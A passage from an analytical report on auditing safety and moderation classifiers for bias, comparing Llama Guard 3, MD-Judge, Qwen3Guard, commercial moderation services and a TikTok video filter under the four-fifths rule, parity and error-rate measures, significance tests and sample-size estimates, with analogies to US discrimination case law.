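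The Central American sentences may therefore come largely from pornographic sites or escort advertisements that label women by nationality. They may also include one template repeated across many pages. If so, they would provide much less evidence than their number suggests, and the audit's confidence intervals, which treat each sentence as independent, would be too narrow. The audit does not describe what the sentences contain, but reading a hundred of them could settle the matter. Until someone does, the 95.9 per cent is equally weak evidence that Llama Guard was biased against Central Americans and that it was right.

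### Scoring the guards

The impact ratios below compare pass rates, where the pass rate is one minus the flag rate. For example, Llama Guard passes 69.9 per cent of mentions of women and 80.6 per cent of mentions of men, an impact ratio of 0.87.

| Comparison | Guard model | Times as often flagged | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio | Below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Llama Guard 3 | 1.55 | 10.7 | 0.87 | No |
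| | MD-Judge | 1.38 | 12.0 | 0.83 | No |
| | Qwen3Guard | 1.34 | 14.4 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Transgender and cisgender | Llama Guard 3 | 1.77 | 16.6 | 0.79 | Yes |
| | MD-Judge | 1.46 | 15.1 | 0.77 | Yes |
| | Qwen3Guard | 1.57 | 24.7 | 0.56 | Yes |

For women, the higher a guard's relative burden, the better it does under the rule. Llama Guard flags mentions of women 1.55 times as often as mentions of men and passes by a wide margin. Qwen3Guard has the smallest multiple, 1.34, but is the only guard that fails. All three fail on mentions of transgender people, though Llama Guard, which again has the largest multiple, fails only narrowly.

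### Why good filters pass

The reason is arithmetical. Let *a* be the false positive rate for the best-treated group and *b* the rate for another group. Their pass rates among harmless items are 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*, and the rule indicates adverse impact when

(1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*) < 0.8.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *a* gives 1 − *b* < 0.8 − 0.8*a*, and rearranging that gives

*b* > 0.2 + 0.8*a*.

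The same formula works for flag rates. It sets a cut-off for the second group that depends on how often the filter blocks the first:

| Rate for the best-treated group (*a*) | The other group's rate must exceed | As a multiple of *a* | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8% | 20.8 | 19.8 |
| 5% | 24% | 4.8 | 19 |
| 10% | 28% | 2.8 | 18 |
| 20% | 36% | 1.8 | 16 |
| 40% | 52% | 1.3 | 12 |

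A filter passes with an impact ratio of 0.81 if it blocks 1 per cent of harmless texts about one group and 20 per cent of those about another. No filter can fail if its rate for the worst-treated group is 20 per cent or less. The rule becomes stricter as a filter blocks more text overall, as it did for Qwen3Guard, which flagged 42.1 per cent of mentions of men. The cut-off for women was therefore 53.7 per cent, and Qwen3Guard exceeded it. Llama Guard flagged 30.1 per cent of mentions of women, below its cut-off of 35.5 per cent.

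An operator can therefore often pass by blocking less. If Qwen3Guard flagged half as many sentences about women and half as many about men, its impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.91, but it would still flag mentions of women 1.34 times as often as mentions of men. Blocking fewer harmless sentences benefits everybody, but it does nothing about the inequality that the rule is supposed to measure.

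The formula's comparison group is also a problem. In Llama Guard's regional results, the best-treated group is Western Europe, with a flag rate of 6.5 per cent, which puts the cut-off at 25.2 per cent. Seven of the other nine regions exceed it, including Northern America at 30.3 per cent and Australia and New Zealand at 36.9 per cent. Yet Stranisci and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared each of these two regions with all the others combined. With ten groups, one is likely to have an unusually low flag rate, and the rule makes that group the standard for all the others.

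### One word list, two verdicts

The choice of sample can affect the test result more than the choice of filter. In the final version of their earlier study, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied the Shutterstock list to the same Common Crawl snapshot, but to all sentences that named a person in their database. The list removed 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men and 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women, so it easily passed with an impact ratio of 0.98. In the 2026 audit, the same list flagged 47.3 per cent of mentions of men and 61.4 per cent of mentions of women, and clearly failed with a ratio of 0.73.

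In the sample where the list passed, it removed mentions of women at 1.83 times the rate for men, compared with 1.30 times in the audit. One study counted named Westerners and the other counted all mentions of women and men, but that difference cannot explain why the list passed where the relative burden on women was heavier. It passed because the removal rate in ordinary text is low. Another tool in the earlier study, profanity-check, removed 0.21 per cent of mentions of Western men and 0.89 per cent of mentions of Western women, which is more than four times as often, but its impact ratio is 0.99.

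Ordinary text is closer to what most filters handle in use. An auditor who used this more realistic sample would almost never see a filter fail, but would see many fail on a sample full of suspicious sentences. A standard that specified the ratio but let the company choose the sample would mean very little.

### Passing and failing a drug test

Judges faced the same problem in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about hair tests for Boston police officers. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, against 30 of 10,885 on white ones, according to Judge Kayatta's opinion. Black officers were 4.7 times as likely to test positive, but the impact ratio for passing was 0.99. The officers denied using cocaine and argued that the test produced false positives on hair types common among Black people. A filter that mistakes the name of a group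 for abuse would make an error similar to the one they alleged.

The trial judge, George O'Toole, considered only the pass rates and ruled for the city, writing that "the question is not even close". He refused to look at failure rates because the federal Guidelines refer to "selection" and not "exclusion", as Califano and Kappelman (2012) reported in a commentary on the ruling. On appeal, the First Circuit illustrated the consequence of that reading with a hypothetical police department that fires 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white officers. The department satisfies the four-fifths rule because 82 per cent of the Black officers keep their jobs.

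The court then tried counting firings. By that measure, the department would fail if it fired one Black officer and nobody else, since the other officers' firing rate of zero is less than four-fifths of any rate above zero. The judges considered this clearly wrong as well. They were equally unimpressed by the parties' arguments over whether Black officers were one percentage point more likely to test positive or five times as likely. Both were true of the 2003 results.

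Their solution was to ask only whether chance could explain the gap, and to leave its size for the later steps of the case. They reasoned that small gaps would rarely reach court, because proving them takes a large sample, which plaintiffs often don't have. Filter auditors usually have a large sample, so a significance test would screen out very few of the small gaps they find.

The court also did not require the officers to prove at the first step that their test results were wrong. It held that the test's accuracy was a separate matter, perhaps relevant to business necessity. By that reasoning, the flag rates in the Stranisci audit would be legitimate grounds for opening an inquiry even without reliable labels, but they would not show whether the guards had a good reason to flag what they did.

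### Ratio or difference

An auditor who gives up the impact ratio could instead use the ratio of block rates, as in the "times as often" column above, or the difference between them. For mentions of women, these two measures rank the guards in opposite orders, with Llama Guard worst by ratio and Qwen3Guard worst by difference. For transgender mentions, the two measures and the impact ratio produce three different rankings.

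The ratio of block rates shows the inequality that the four-fifths rule misses. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless texts about one group and 20 per cent of those about another, the ratio is 20. The ratio is less useful when errors are very rare. If a filter wrongly blocks one in 100,000 harmless texts about one group and three in 100,000 about another, the ratio is 3, but the disparity amounts to only 20 extra blocks per million harmless texts about the second group. In a small test set, one or two texts could double or halve the ratio, and it is undefined if the filter blocks no harmless texts about the first group.

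The difference is more concrete. If a filter's false positive rate is three points higher for texts about transgender people, it wrongly blocks 30,000 more of every million harmless texts about them than it would at the other group's rate. But three points could mean 1 per cent against 4, where one group's texts are four times as likely to be blocked, or 41 per cent against 44, where both groups' texts are blocked at nearly the same high rate. A limit of five points would pass every filter whose highest error rate was below 5 per cent. The four-fifths rule has the same fault to a greater degree, since for a good filter it amounts to a limit of nearly 20 points.

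Differences have a statistical advantage for filters because they are easier to detect when rates are close to zero. Raghavan and Kim point out that it takes less data to tell 0.1 per cent from 5.1 per cent than to tell 50 per cent from 55 per cent. It takes about a tenth as much by the usual sample-size formula.

A less obvious measure is the odds ratio, which OFCCP, the Labor Department's contractor-compliance office, has used alongside the four-fifths rule in hiring cases. The odds of a flag are the number of flagged sentences divided by the number that pass, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. The measured inequality is the same whether the auditor counts blocks or passes, because switching between them only inverts the ratio. For mentions of women, the odds ratio is 1.79 for both Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard and slightly better, at 1.68, for MD-Judge. When errors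 are rare, however, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of block rates, so it is just as unstable. Odds are also harder to explain to the people a filter affects.

The ratio and the difference mislead in different cases, so an auditor could use both and investigate a filter only when both exceed their limits. Suppose the limits were a ratio of 1.25, the upper bound in the Aequitas toolkit's check, and a difference of one percentage point. The auditor would then investigate the filter with error rates of 1 and 20 per cent, but not the one with rates of one and three in 100,000. The auditor would also not investigate the filter with rates of 41 and 44 per cent, although both rates are far too high.

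The one-point limit is only an illustration. The First Circuit doubted that any single number could serve as the limit in every case, because the importance of a gap depends on what happens to the people it disadvantages. It compared a small rise in a drug's mild side effects with the same rise in deaths. Similarly, a one-point gap in a filter might be tolerable in a game's chat window but not on a helpline for transgender teenagers.

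## Commercial moderation services: equal flagging against equal error rates

Many companies use a moderation service, such as Google's or OpenAI's, instead of building their own safety filter. Two research teams published audits of these services in 2025 and reached opposite verdicts on Google's. One found that Google's service flagged comments about different groups at nearly the same rate, which made it the fairest of four services. The other found that it wrongly flagged more harmless text than any of its four rivals. Both results can be right because the teams measured different things.

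### Error rates for five services

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. Four came from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The fifth, Perspective, came from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which offered it free to publishers and researchers.

The texts came from four public collections. Civil Comments contains online comments that average 48 words, and HateXplain contains short social media posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which belittles a group without using slurs or threats. ToxiGen is partly machine-written. The researchers balanced the collections so that about half of the texts were hateful. Each cell below gives the false positive rate and then the false negative rate, in per cent.

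| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

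Google had the highest false positive rate on every collection. The gap between Google and Perspective was widest on Civil Comments, where Google's rate was 58.4 per cent and Perspective's was 3.3 per cent, but Perspective may have had an advantage there because its developer, Jigsaw, also published that collection. On HateXplain, Google's rate was 76.8 per cent and Perspective's was 42.3 per cent.

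OpenAI's published false negative rate of 33.2 per cent on ToxiGen looks like a misprint. On a collection where half the texts are hateful, the published accuracy of 70.3 per cent would mean that OpenAI missed about 54 per cent of the hateful texts.

The audit covers eight groups but publishes few error rates for them. The most extreme are for Google's service on ToxiGen. Of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google flagged 385. Even if those included all 200 hateful texts, Google wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The researchers report a false positive rate as high as 99 per cent for Google's service on texts about Jewish and disabled people.

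For most other comparisons between groups, the researchers used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. To make groups comparable, the researchers mixed each group's texts with an equal number drawn from the whole collection. On ToxiGen, Google's results ranged from 41 per cent for disabled people to 76 per cent for women, and OpenAI's from 82 per cent for women to 93 per cent for disabled people. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which helps in comparing services. But it cannot show whether a group suffers more from wrongful blocks or from missed abuse, which an auditor needs to know.

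### Flag rates for four services

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested moderation services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai, as well as Perspective. They mainly measured the demographic parity difference, the gap in percentage points between two groups' flag rates, where zero counts as perfectly fair. They used comments from a Jigsaw collection, which annotators had labeled with the gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation mentioned, and added 1,147 political comments from Reddit.

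OpenAI did worst, with gaps in flag rates of 13.2 points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Google's gaps were very small, close to those of the researchers' "Always Fair" baseline, which flags comments at random with a probability of one half.

That baseline is fair only in that its error rates are the same for every group. It would wrongly flag half of the harmless comments and miss half of the harmful ones. Google's false positive rate on Civil Comments was above 50 per cent, although the service also caught 98.2 per cent of the hateful comments. Achara and Chhabra noticed that Google flagged a much larger share of comments than the other services did, but their measure does not penalise this.

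Their grouping could also hide differences. They compared comments about heterosexual people with comments about everyone else combined, so a service could be harsh on gay people and lenient on bisexual people and still show no difference overall. For disability, they compared physical disabilities with all other disabilities, which does not measure how a service treats disabled people compared with people who aren't disabled.

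### How a poor filter passes a parity test

A filter that blocks 98 per cent of texts about one group and 99 per cent of texts about another has a parity difference of one point. It also blocks almost every harmless text. A filter that blocks nothing does better still, with a difference of zero. (The four-fifths rule would at least catch the first of these filters, because pass rates of 2 and 1 per cent have a ratio of 0.5.)

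The problem affects ordinary filters too. Let *h* be the share of a group's texts that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful texts that the filter catches, and *f* its false positive rate. Then

flag rate = *h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*.

Suppose the filter has the same *c* and the same *f* for groups A and B, so that it makes errors equally often for both. Subtracting one flag rate from the other gives

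gap in flag rates = (*h* for B − *h* for A) × (*c* − *f*).

The better a filter separates harmful text from harmless text, the larger *c* − *f* is, and it is zero for a filter that flags text at random. So if text that mentions group B is more often harmful, a good filter will show a larger parity gap than a bad one, even when both treat the groups alike.

The table below applies the error rates from Civil Comments to two imaginary groups. Ten per cent of the texts about group A and 20 per cent of the texts about group B are harmful.

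| Filter | Accuracy on Civil Comments | Flag rate, group A | Flag rate, group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Google | 69.9% | 62% | 66% | 4.0 |
| Microsoft | 75.8% | 26% | 31% | 5.2 |
| OpenAI | 78.6% | 23% | 29% | 5.7 |
| Perspective | 87.8% | 11% | 18% | 7.6 |
| Amazon | 92.2% | 16% | 24% | 8.4 |

Amazon's service is the most accurate of the five on these comments, but its parity score makes it look the most unfair. An operator could therefore get a better parity score by buying a less accurate filter.

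Accuracy does not fully explain the gaps in the second audit. OpenAI's gaps were larger than Perspective's, when by this arithmetic they should have been smaller. This suggests that OpenAI's errors fell unevenly across groups, especially for sexual orientation, although the teams list different versions of its model.

### Differences in data and thresholds

Both teams used comments that Jigsaw had released, so wholly different material does not explain their disagreement. Hartmann and colleagues, however, made half of each group's texts hateful. With that balance, equal error rates produce equal flag rates, so any gap in flag rates must come from the filter. Achara and Chhabra describe no such balancing, so some of the gaps they found may exist only because certain groups attract more abuse.

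They tried to correct for this by repeating the comparison on only the comments that another classifier had labelled negative. But negative comments are not necessarily harmful, and the classifier had labelled 67.3 per cent of all the comments negative. The Jigsaw comments came with human toxicity labels, so they could have calculated false positive rates from the same data.

The results also depend on the threshold. Achara and Chhabra treated a comment as flagged if any of a service's scores reached 0.5, except for OpenAI, whose own flag they used. Perspective's documentation recommended a threshold of at least 0.7. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.7, Perspective's parity score improved and Google's got worse. This would be expected if Google had done well partly by flagging most comments about every group, since differences between groups can show up once fewer comments are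 flagged.

Perspective missed 75.4 per cent of hateful texts on ToxiGen, but its AUC was 82.9 per cent, so a better threshold might have fixed this. Google's AUC was 67.4 per cent on Civil Comments and 52.2 per cent on HateXplain, so no threshold would have made it accurate on either dataset.

Google's labels may be part of the reason. Its service scores each text on sixteen topics, including health, politics, finance, and religion and belief. A harmless sentence about Judaism should score high for religion, and one about a disability high for health. If an auditor counts any high score as a flag, these correct labels become false positives, and they would be most common for the two groups with Google's worst results. Hartmann and colleagues chose the scores that best matched each collection and then used the highest of them, which should have reduced the problem. *Watching the Watchers*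 (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), a preliminary version of the audit, reported that the result held for different choices of labels but could not "entirely rule out an error on our end".

Anyone who repeats the audit should publish results for each label separately. An operator who blocks everything that scores high for religion has chosen poor settings, and changing them would be much easier than retraining the model.

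### Swapping one word

Texts about one group may be harder to judge than texts about another, which makes error rates difficult to compare. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also ran a word-swap test, in which they changed only the identity word. They paired 34 words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". This produced 25,738 pairs of texts from short templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts.

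"Being Jewish is fun" scored 0.40 on average across the services, while "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. "Being Latinx is fun" scored 0.24, compared with 0.33 for the same sentence about being white. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores in every service and in both sets of sentences. The effect was strongest for "gay": sentences with that word scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. OpenAI, which ranked last for equal flagging, was the least affected by swaps.

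Most of the other effects were small, and a small change matters only if it moves the score across the operator's threshold. A rise from 0.36 to 0.40 doesn't affect the decision if a company blocks at 0.5. An auditor should therefore count how many swaps change the decision as well as measure how far they move the score.

To find which words contributed to the errors, the researchers used SHAP, a method that hides words in various combinations and credits each word with part of the score. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" contributed heavily to false positives. For Google, 26 of the 50 most influential groups of words referred to identities. Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives. For four of the services, they attributed 15 to 27 per cent of the errors to a neutral mention of a group, compared with 6 per cent for Perspective. They judged 13 per cent of Perspective's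 supposed errors and 10 per cent of OpenAI's to be hateful.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely disproportionately on identity words. The results for "gay" support this well, but the SHAP analysis covered only mistakes, so it cannot show how often the services let through harmless mentions of the same groups.

The swap test also has a weakness, because changing a word can change what a sentence means. One HateXplain post accused the Muslim world of persecuting Christians, and after the swap it accused the Christian world of persecuting Christians. The test also paired "trans" with "straight", though many transgender people are straight. Short, neutral sentences avoid most of these problems, but they are unlike much of what people post.

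### Which rate to equalise

An auditor could require equal flag rates, equal false positive rates, or the same decision whenever one identity word replaces another. Equal false positive rates are closest to the comparison courts make in hiring cases, with harmless texts in place of qualified applicants. Requiring equal flag rates would be like requiring an employer to hire the same share of applicants from each group, whether or not they were qualified.

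The word-swap test is closer to a test for disparate treatment than one for disparate impact. It shows whether the word itself affected the decision, much like experiments in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names.

Equal flagging and equal error rates conflict when a larger share of the texts about one group is harmful. In the invented example at the start of this report, a filter with equal error rates would flag 125 of the 1,000 texts about group A and 200 of the 1,000 about group B.

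An operator could equalise these flag rates by flagging only 125 texts about group B, but this would expose group B to more abuse. Even if all 125 were harmful, the filter would miss 75 of the 200 harmful texts instead of 40. Alternatively, the operator could flag 200 texts about group A, which would silence more harmless discussion of that group. If 80 of those texts were harmful, as before, the other 120 would be harmless, up from 45. By the formula above, a filter can have both equal flag rates and equal error rates only if the groups attract the same share of harmful text or the filter is no better than chance.

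Equal false positive rates can also conflict with the word-swap test. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four language models to classify sentences from HateCheck, a collection of short test cases for hate speech detectors. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical apart from the group named, the gap fell to 3.6 percentage points. Much of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

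A word-swap test leaves out sentences that have no equivalent for other groups, but the people who write them still have their posts blocked. False positive rates include burdens that come from the way a group talks, so they are the better main measure of disparate impact. The word-swap test is more useful for finding out whether a group's name is causing the flags.

### Missed abuse

Hiring law offers little guidance on false negatives. An employer who hires someone unqualified bears most of the harm, whereas an insult that a filter misses harms the people it targets.

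Filters miss abuse aimed at some groups more often than abuse aimed at others. Hartmann and colleagues found that most services often missed hate aimed at disabled people, and that Microsoft's in particular tended to miss hate aimed at Asian and Latino people. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, one of the guard models in the previous section, on 7,838 machine-written texts. The model missed 27.0 per cent of hateful texts about sexuality, compared with 14.9 per cent of those about religion.

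Differences in wording could explain some of that gap, but not the gap Wang and Song found for women, because they used 325 hateful sentences, each in seven versions that differed only in the group named. The model Hy4 Preview's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for the versions about women than for those about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. Both models scored above 95 per cent for accuracy on the whole collection, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences.

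The models' written explanations suggest why. Hy4 interpreted "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. It also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general. One could defend the distinction only for the first sentence, since women are half the population and a hostile remark about a woman often concerns one person.

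Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it did not significantly reduce the gap for either model. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A written policy can therefore weaken protection for a group it leaves out.

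Unequal false negatives complicate the obvious remedy for wrongful blocks, which is to loosen the filter. A company that switched from Google to Perspective would have made roughly that change. For every 1,000 harmless and 1,000 hateful texts, the error rates in Hartmann's audit imply the following:

| Switching from Google to Perspective | Extra harmless texts let through | Extra hateful texts let through |
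|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 551 | 191 |
| ToxiGen | 379 | 399 |

On Civil Comments this looks like a good trade. On ToxiGen, which contains more subtle abuse, the company would let through more additional hateful texts than harmless ones, and the hateful texts target the same groups the change is supposed to help. In most real traffic, harmless texts far outnumber hateful ones, so more people would benefit than the table suggests. But a simple count gives a missed threat and a blocked comment equal weight, even though the missed threat can do more damage.

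An audit standard that limited only the gap in false positives would reward a company for loosening its filter until it blocked hardly anything, so the auditor also needs to check false negatives for each group. Hartmann and colleagues took this approach in principle, comparing groups on the basis that both error rates should be equal across them. A better model can reduce both error rates, which a change of threshold cannot do.

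### The services since 2024

The results for the five services date from 2024, and some of the products have since changed or will soon be discontinued. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers customers no direct help in moving to another service. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study it, but does not repeat the comparison of services.

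OpenAI has since replaced the models that both audits tested. Hartmann's team listed text-moderation-001, and Achara and Chhabra used text-moderation-007. Developers now use the name "omni-moderation-latest", which OpenAI can point to a new model. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested the newer Omni-Moderation on reclaimed slurs, a much narrower task than either 2025 audit covered.

Retraining can change results substantially. When researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. Jigsaw gave users no way to keep the older version. In 2024 Amazon and Microsoft did not disclose which model versions they were running, so customers could not tell whether an audit still applied to the filter they were using.

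## A classifier for TikTok clips: small samples and the specific cause of a gap

When a group has only a few items in the test data, a gap in error rates may be due to chance. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, faced this problem with a video filter whose smallest group had 12 harmless clips. They found no reliable gap in the filter's decisions, but did find one in how much of each clip's text the filter read.

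### The filter and its errors

MTikGuard is an academic system for keeping harmful TikTok clips away from children. It samples frames from a clip, transcribes the speech, reads any on-screen text, and joins the transcript and on-screen text into one string. One model processes the frames and another the text, and a final layer combines their outputs to assign one of four labels: safe, adult content, harmful content or suicide. Subasi and Chudziak counted any of the last three labels as a block. The system's creators never released their processed data, so Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt the filter from the public videos and training code, and their results describe this close copy.

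The 790 test clips are mostly in Vietnamese or English. The researchers sorted them with language-detection software, which could not confidently identify the language of 74 clips. They kept those 74 as a third group. The bracketed ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show roughly which true rates are plausible given the data.

| | Vietnamese | English | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
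| All clips | 482 | 234 | 74 |
| Harmless clips | 142 | 46 | 12 |
| Harmless clips that the filter blocks | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| **False positive rate** | 9.9% (6.0–15.9) | 8.7% (3.4–20.3) | 16.7% (4.7–44.8) |
| Harmful clips | 340 | 188 | 62 |
| Harmful clips that the filter misses | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| **False negative rate** | 4.7% | 2.1% | 0% |

The largest gap in false positive rates is eight percentage points, between undetected and English clips. The four-fifths rule does not flag it, because the pass rates of 83.3 and 91.3 per cent have an impact ratio of 0.91. But the false positive rate for undetected clips is 1.9 times the English rate, so an auditor who used the limits suggested earlier (a ratio of 1.25 and a difference of one point) would investigate. None of these measures accounts for how few clips there are. If the filter had blocked one fewer undetected clip, the false positive rate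 for that group would have been 8.3 per cent, slightly below the English rate.

Title VII prohibits discrimination by national origin, for which language is only a rough proxy. A clip that a Vietnamese American narrates in English counts as English here. Subasi and Chudziak make no claim about demographic groups, and the group with the highest rate is a set of clips that the software could not classify, not a language community. The gap between Vietnamese and English is 1.2 points.

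### Fisher's exact test in words

The researchers used Fisher's exact test to check whether chance could explain the eight-point gap. The two groups contain 58 harmless clips, 12 undetected and 46 English, and the filter wrongly blocked six of them. If the grouping made no difference, those six would be like a random draw from all 58.

The test calculates how often such a draw would be at least as lopsided as the real result. In 36 per cent of draws, two or more of the six would be undetected clips. The test also counts draws in which English clips do unusually badly, because the gap could have gone the other way. In 23 per cent of draws, none of the six would be an undetected clip. That outcome is less likely than the actual split, so the test includes it too, for a total of 59 per cent. This total is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant when the p-value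 is below 5 per cent. With six blocks in all, at least four would have had to fall on undetected clips to reach that level.

The 59 per cent is how often a filter that treated the groups alike would produce a gap at least this unlikely. It is not the probability that the filter treats the groups alike. Kaye and Stern's *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (2025), a chapter of a manual for American judges, lists several court opinions that confuse the two, including opinions of the Supreme Court.

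Testing many pairs of groups also raises the risk of a false positive. Subasi and Chudziak compared three groups in pairs on two kinds of error, which made six tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, at least one would still appear significant about 26 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The correction made no difference, because none of the results was significant even before it.

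### Two or three standard deviations

American courts often express the same idea in standard deviations, which measure how far a result typically strays from its expected value by chance. The usual authority is *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a challenge to the selection of grand jurors in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican Americans made up 79.1 per cent of the population, so a random draw of the 870 people summoned over eleven years should have included about 688 of them. The county summoned 339. One standard deviation was about 12 people, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. The U.S. Supreme Court said that in large samples a difference "greater than two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. According to Kaye and Stern, these thresholds correspond to p-values of about 5 and 0.3 per cent.

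A few months later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the method to hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). Hazelwood, a suburban district near St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were Black. In the city and county together, 15.4 per cent of teachers were Black. At that rate, the expected number of Black hires was 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, which was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black, the share was 5.7 per cent. The expected number was then 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which comparison was right.

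In dissent, Justice Stevens reported a law clerk's calculation that chance would produce even the smaller shortfall only about 5 per cent of the time. That shortfall is about 1.7 standard deviations, and chance would produce one that large about 4 per cent of the time, or 8 per cent if equally large surpluses also count. An auditor should therefore choose the comparison group and the version of the test before seeing the results.

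*Castaneda* and *Hazelwood* were about intentional discrimination, but courts use the same statistical tests in the first step of a disparate impact claim. The rule of two or three standard deviations is meant for large samples, so Fisher's exact test is better for 12 clips.

### Too few clips

A non-significant result does not prove that a filter is fair. Kaye and Stern recommend checking a test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real gap. When power is low, they would call the result inconclusive rather than negative. Subasi and Chudziak estimate the power of their eight-point comparison at about 11 per cent. For the test to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a gap, the actual false positive rate for undetected clips would have had to be 45 to 50 per cent.

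The rate for Vietnamese clips would have had to be about 27 to 30 per cent for the significance test to detect a gap. Given the English rate of 8.7 per cent, the four-fifths rule would flag Vietnamese clips at 27 per cent, so on this test set the significance test is about as insensitive as the rule it is supposed to improve on.

Courts have sometimes dealt with small samples by adding more years of data. In the Fourth Circuit's *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a challenge to jury selection, the petitioner wanted to rely on figures for 1977 alone. The judges thought one year was too small a sample to support even a marginal inference of discrimination, so they considered the whole period from 1971 to 1977. A filter's operator can also combine several months of decisions, as long as the model and its threshold stay the same. Subasi and Chudziak could not enlarge their sample this way because their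 test set was fixed.

### Too many clips

A platform that checks millions of decisions has the opposite problem, because even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. Suppose it has ten million labelled harmless clips in each of two languages, and its filter wrongly blocks 5.00 per cent in one and 5.03 per cent in the other. The gap is highly significant, at about three standard deviations, but it amounts to only three extra blocks per 10,000 harmless clips.

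In *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), a case about older workers that Kaye and Stern cite, the p-value was one in 50,000, but the number hired differed from the expected number by only about 50 out of nearly 7,300. The Tenth Circuit held that the statistic was not enough to take the case to trial. In the Boston hair-test case, the First Circuit instead left the size of the gap to the later steps.

A filter audit needs a minimum gap size as well as a significance test. Subasi and Chudziak required a gap of at least five points and a p-value below 0.05. The eight-point gap was large enough but not statistically significant, while a gap of 0.03 points in ten million clips would be significant but too small.

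An auditor can combine both conditions by using a confidence interval for the gap. Suppose the auditor will tolerate a gap of one point. The filter fails if the whole interval is above one point and passes if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes one point, the auditor needs more data. For undetected and English clips, a standard method gives an interval from about nine points in favour of the undetected clips to 37 points against them, so the result is inconclusive.

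In court, the plaintiff has to prove the gap, so inconclusive evidence helps the defendant. If an audit worked the same way, a company could pass by testing its filter on only a few dozen clips. An audit standard should therefore set a minimum sample size, or at least not count an inconclusive result as a pass.

### How many clips are enough

Let *a* and *b* be the true false positive rates for two groups of equal size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent level, an auditor needs approximately

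7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*b* − *a*)²

harmless items in each group.

| False positive rates | Gap in percentage points | Harmless items needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7% and 16.7% | 8 | 270 |
| 10% and 12% | 2 | 3,800 |
| 5% and 7% | 2 | 2,200 |
| 1% and 3% | 2 | 770 |
| 5% and 5.1% | 0.1 | 750,000 |

Detecting a two-point gap takes between several hundred and several thousand harmless items per group, and more if the auditor corrects for multiple comparisons. Detecting a gap half that size takes roughly four times as many.

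Only 12 of the 790 test clips were both harmless and in an undetected language. If an auditor drew clips at random from a similar collection, finding 3,800 such clips would mean labelling about 250,000. Adding English clips would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Sampling the small groups more heavily requires much less labelling, and anyone compiling error reports by language for European regulators will probably have to do this for the less common languages.

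A larger sample does not correct biased labels or an unrepresentative collection. Kaye and Stern point out that it reduces only random error.

### Naming the practice

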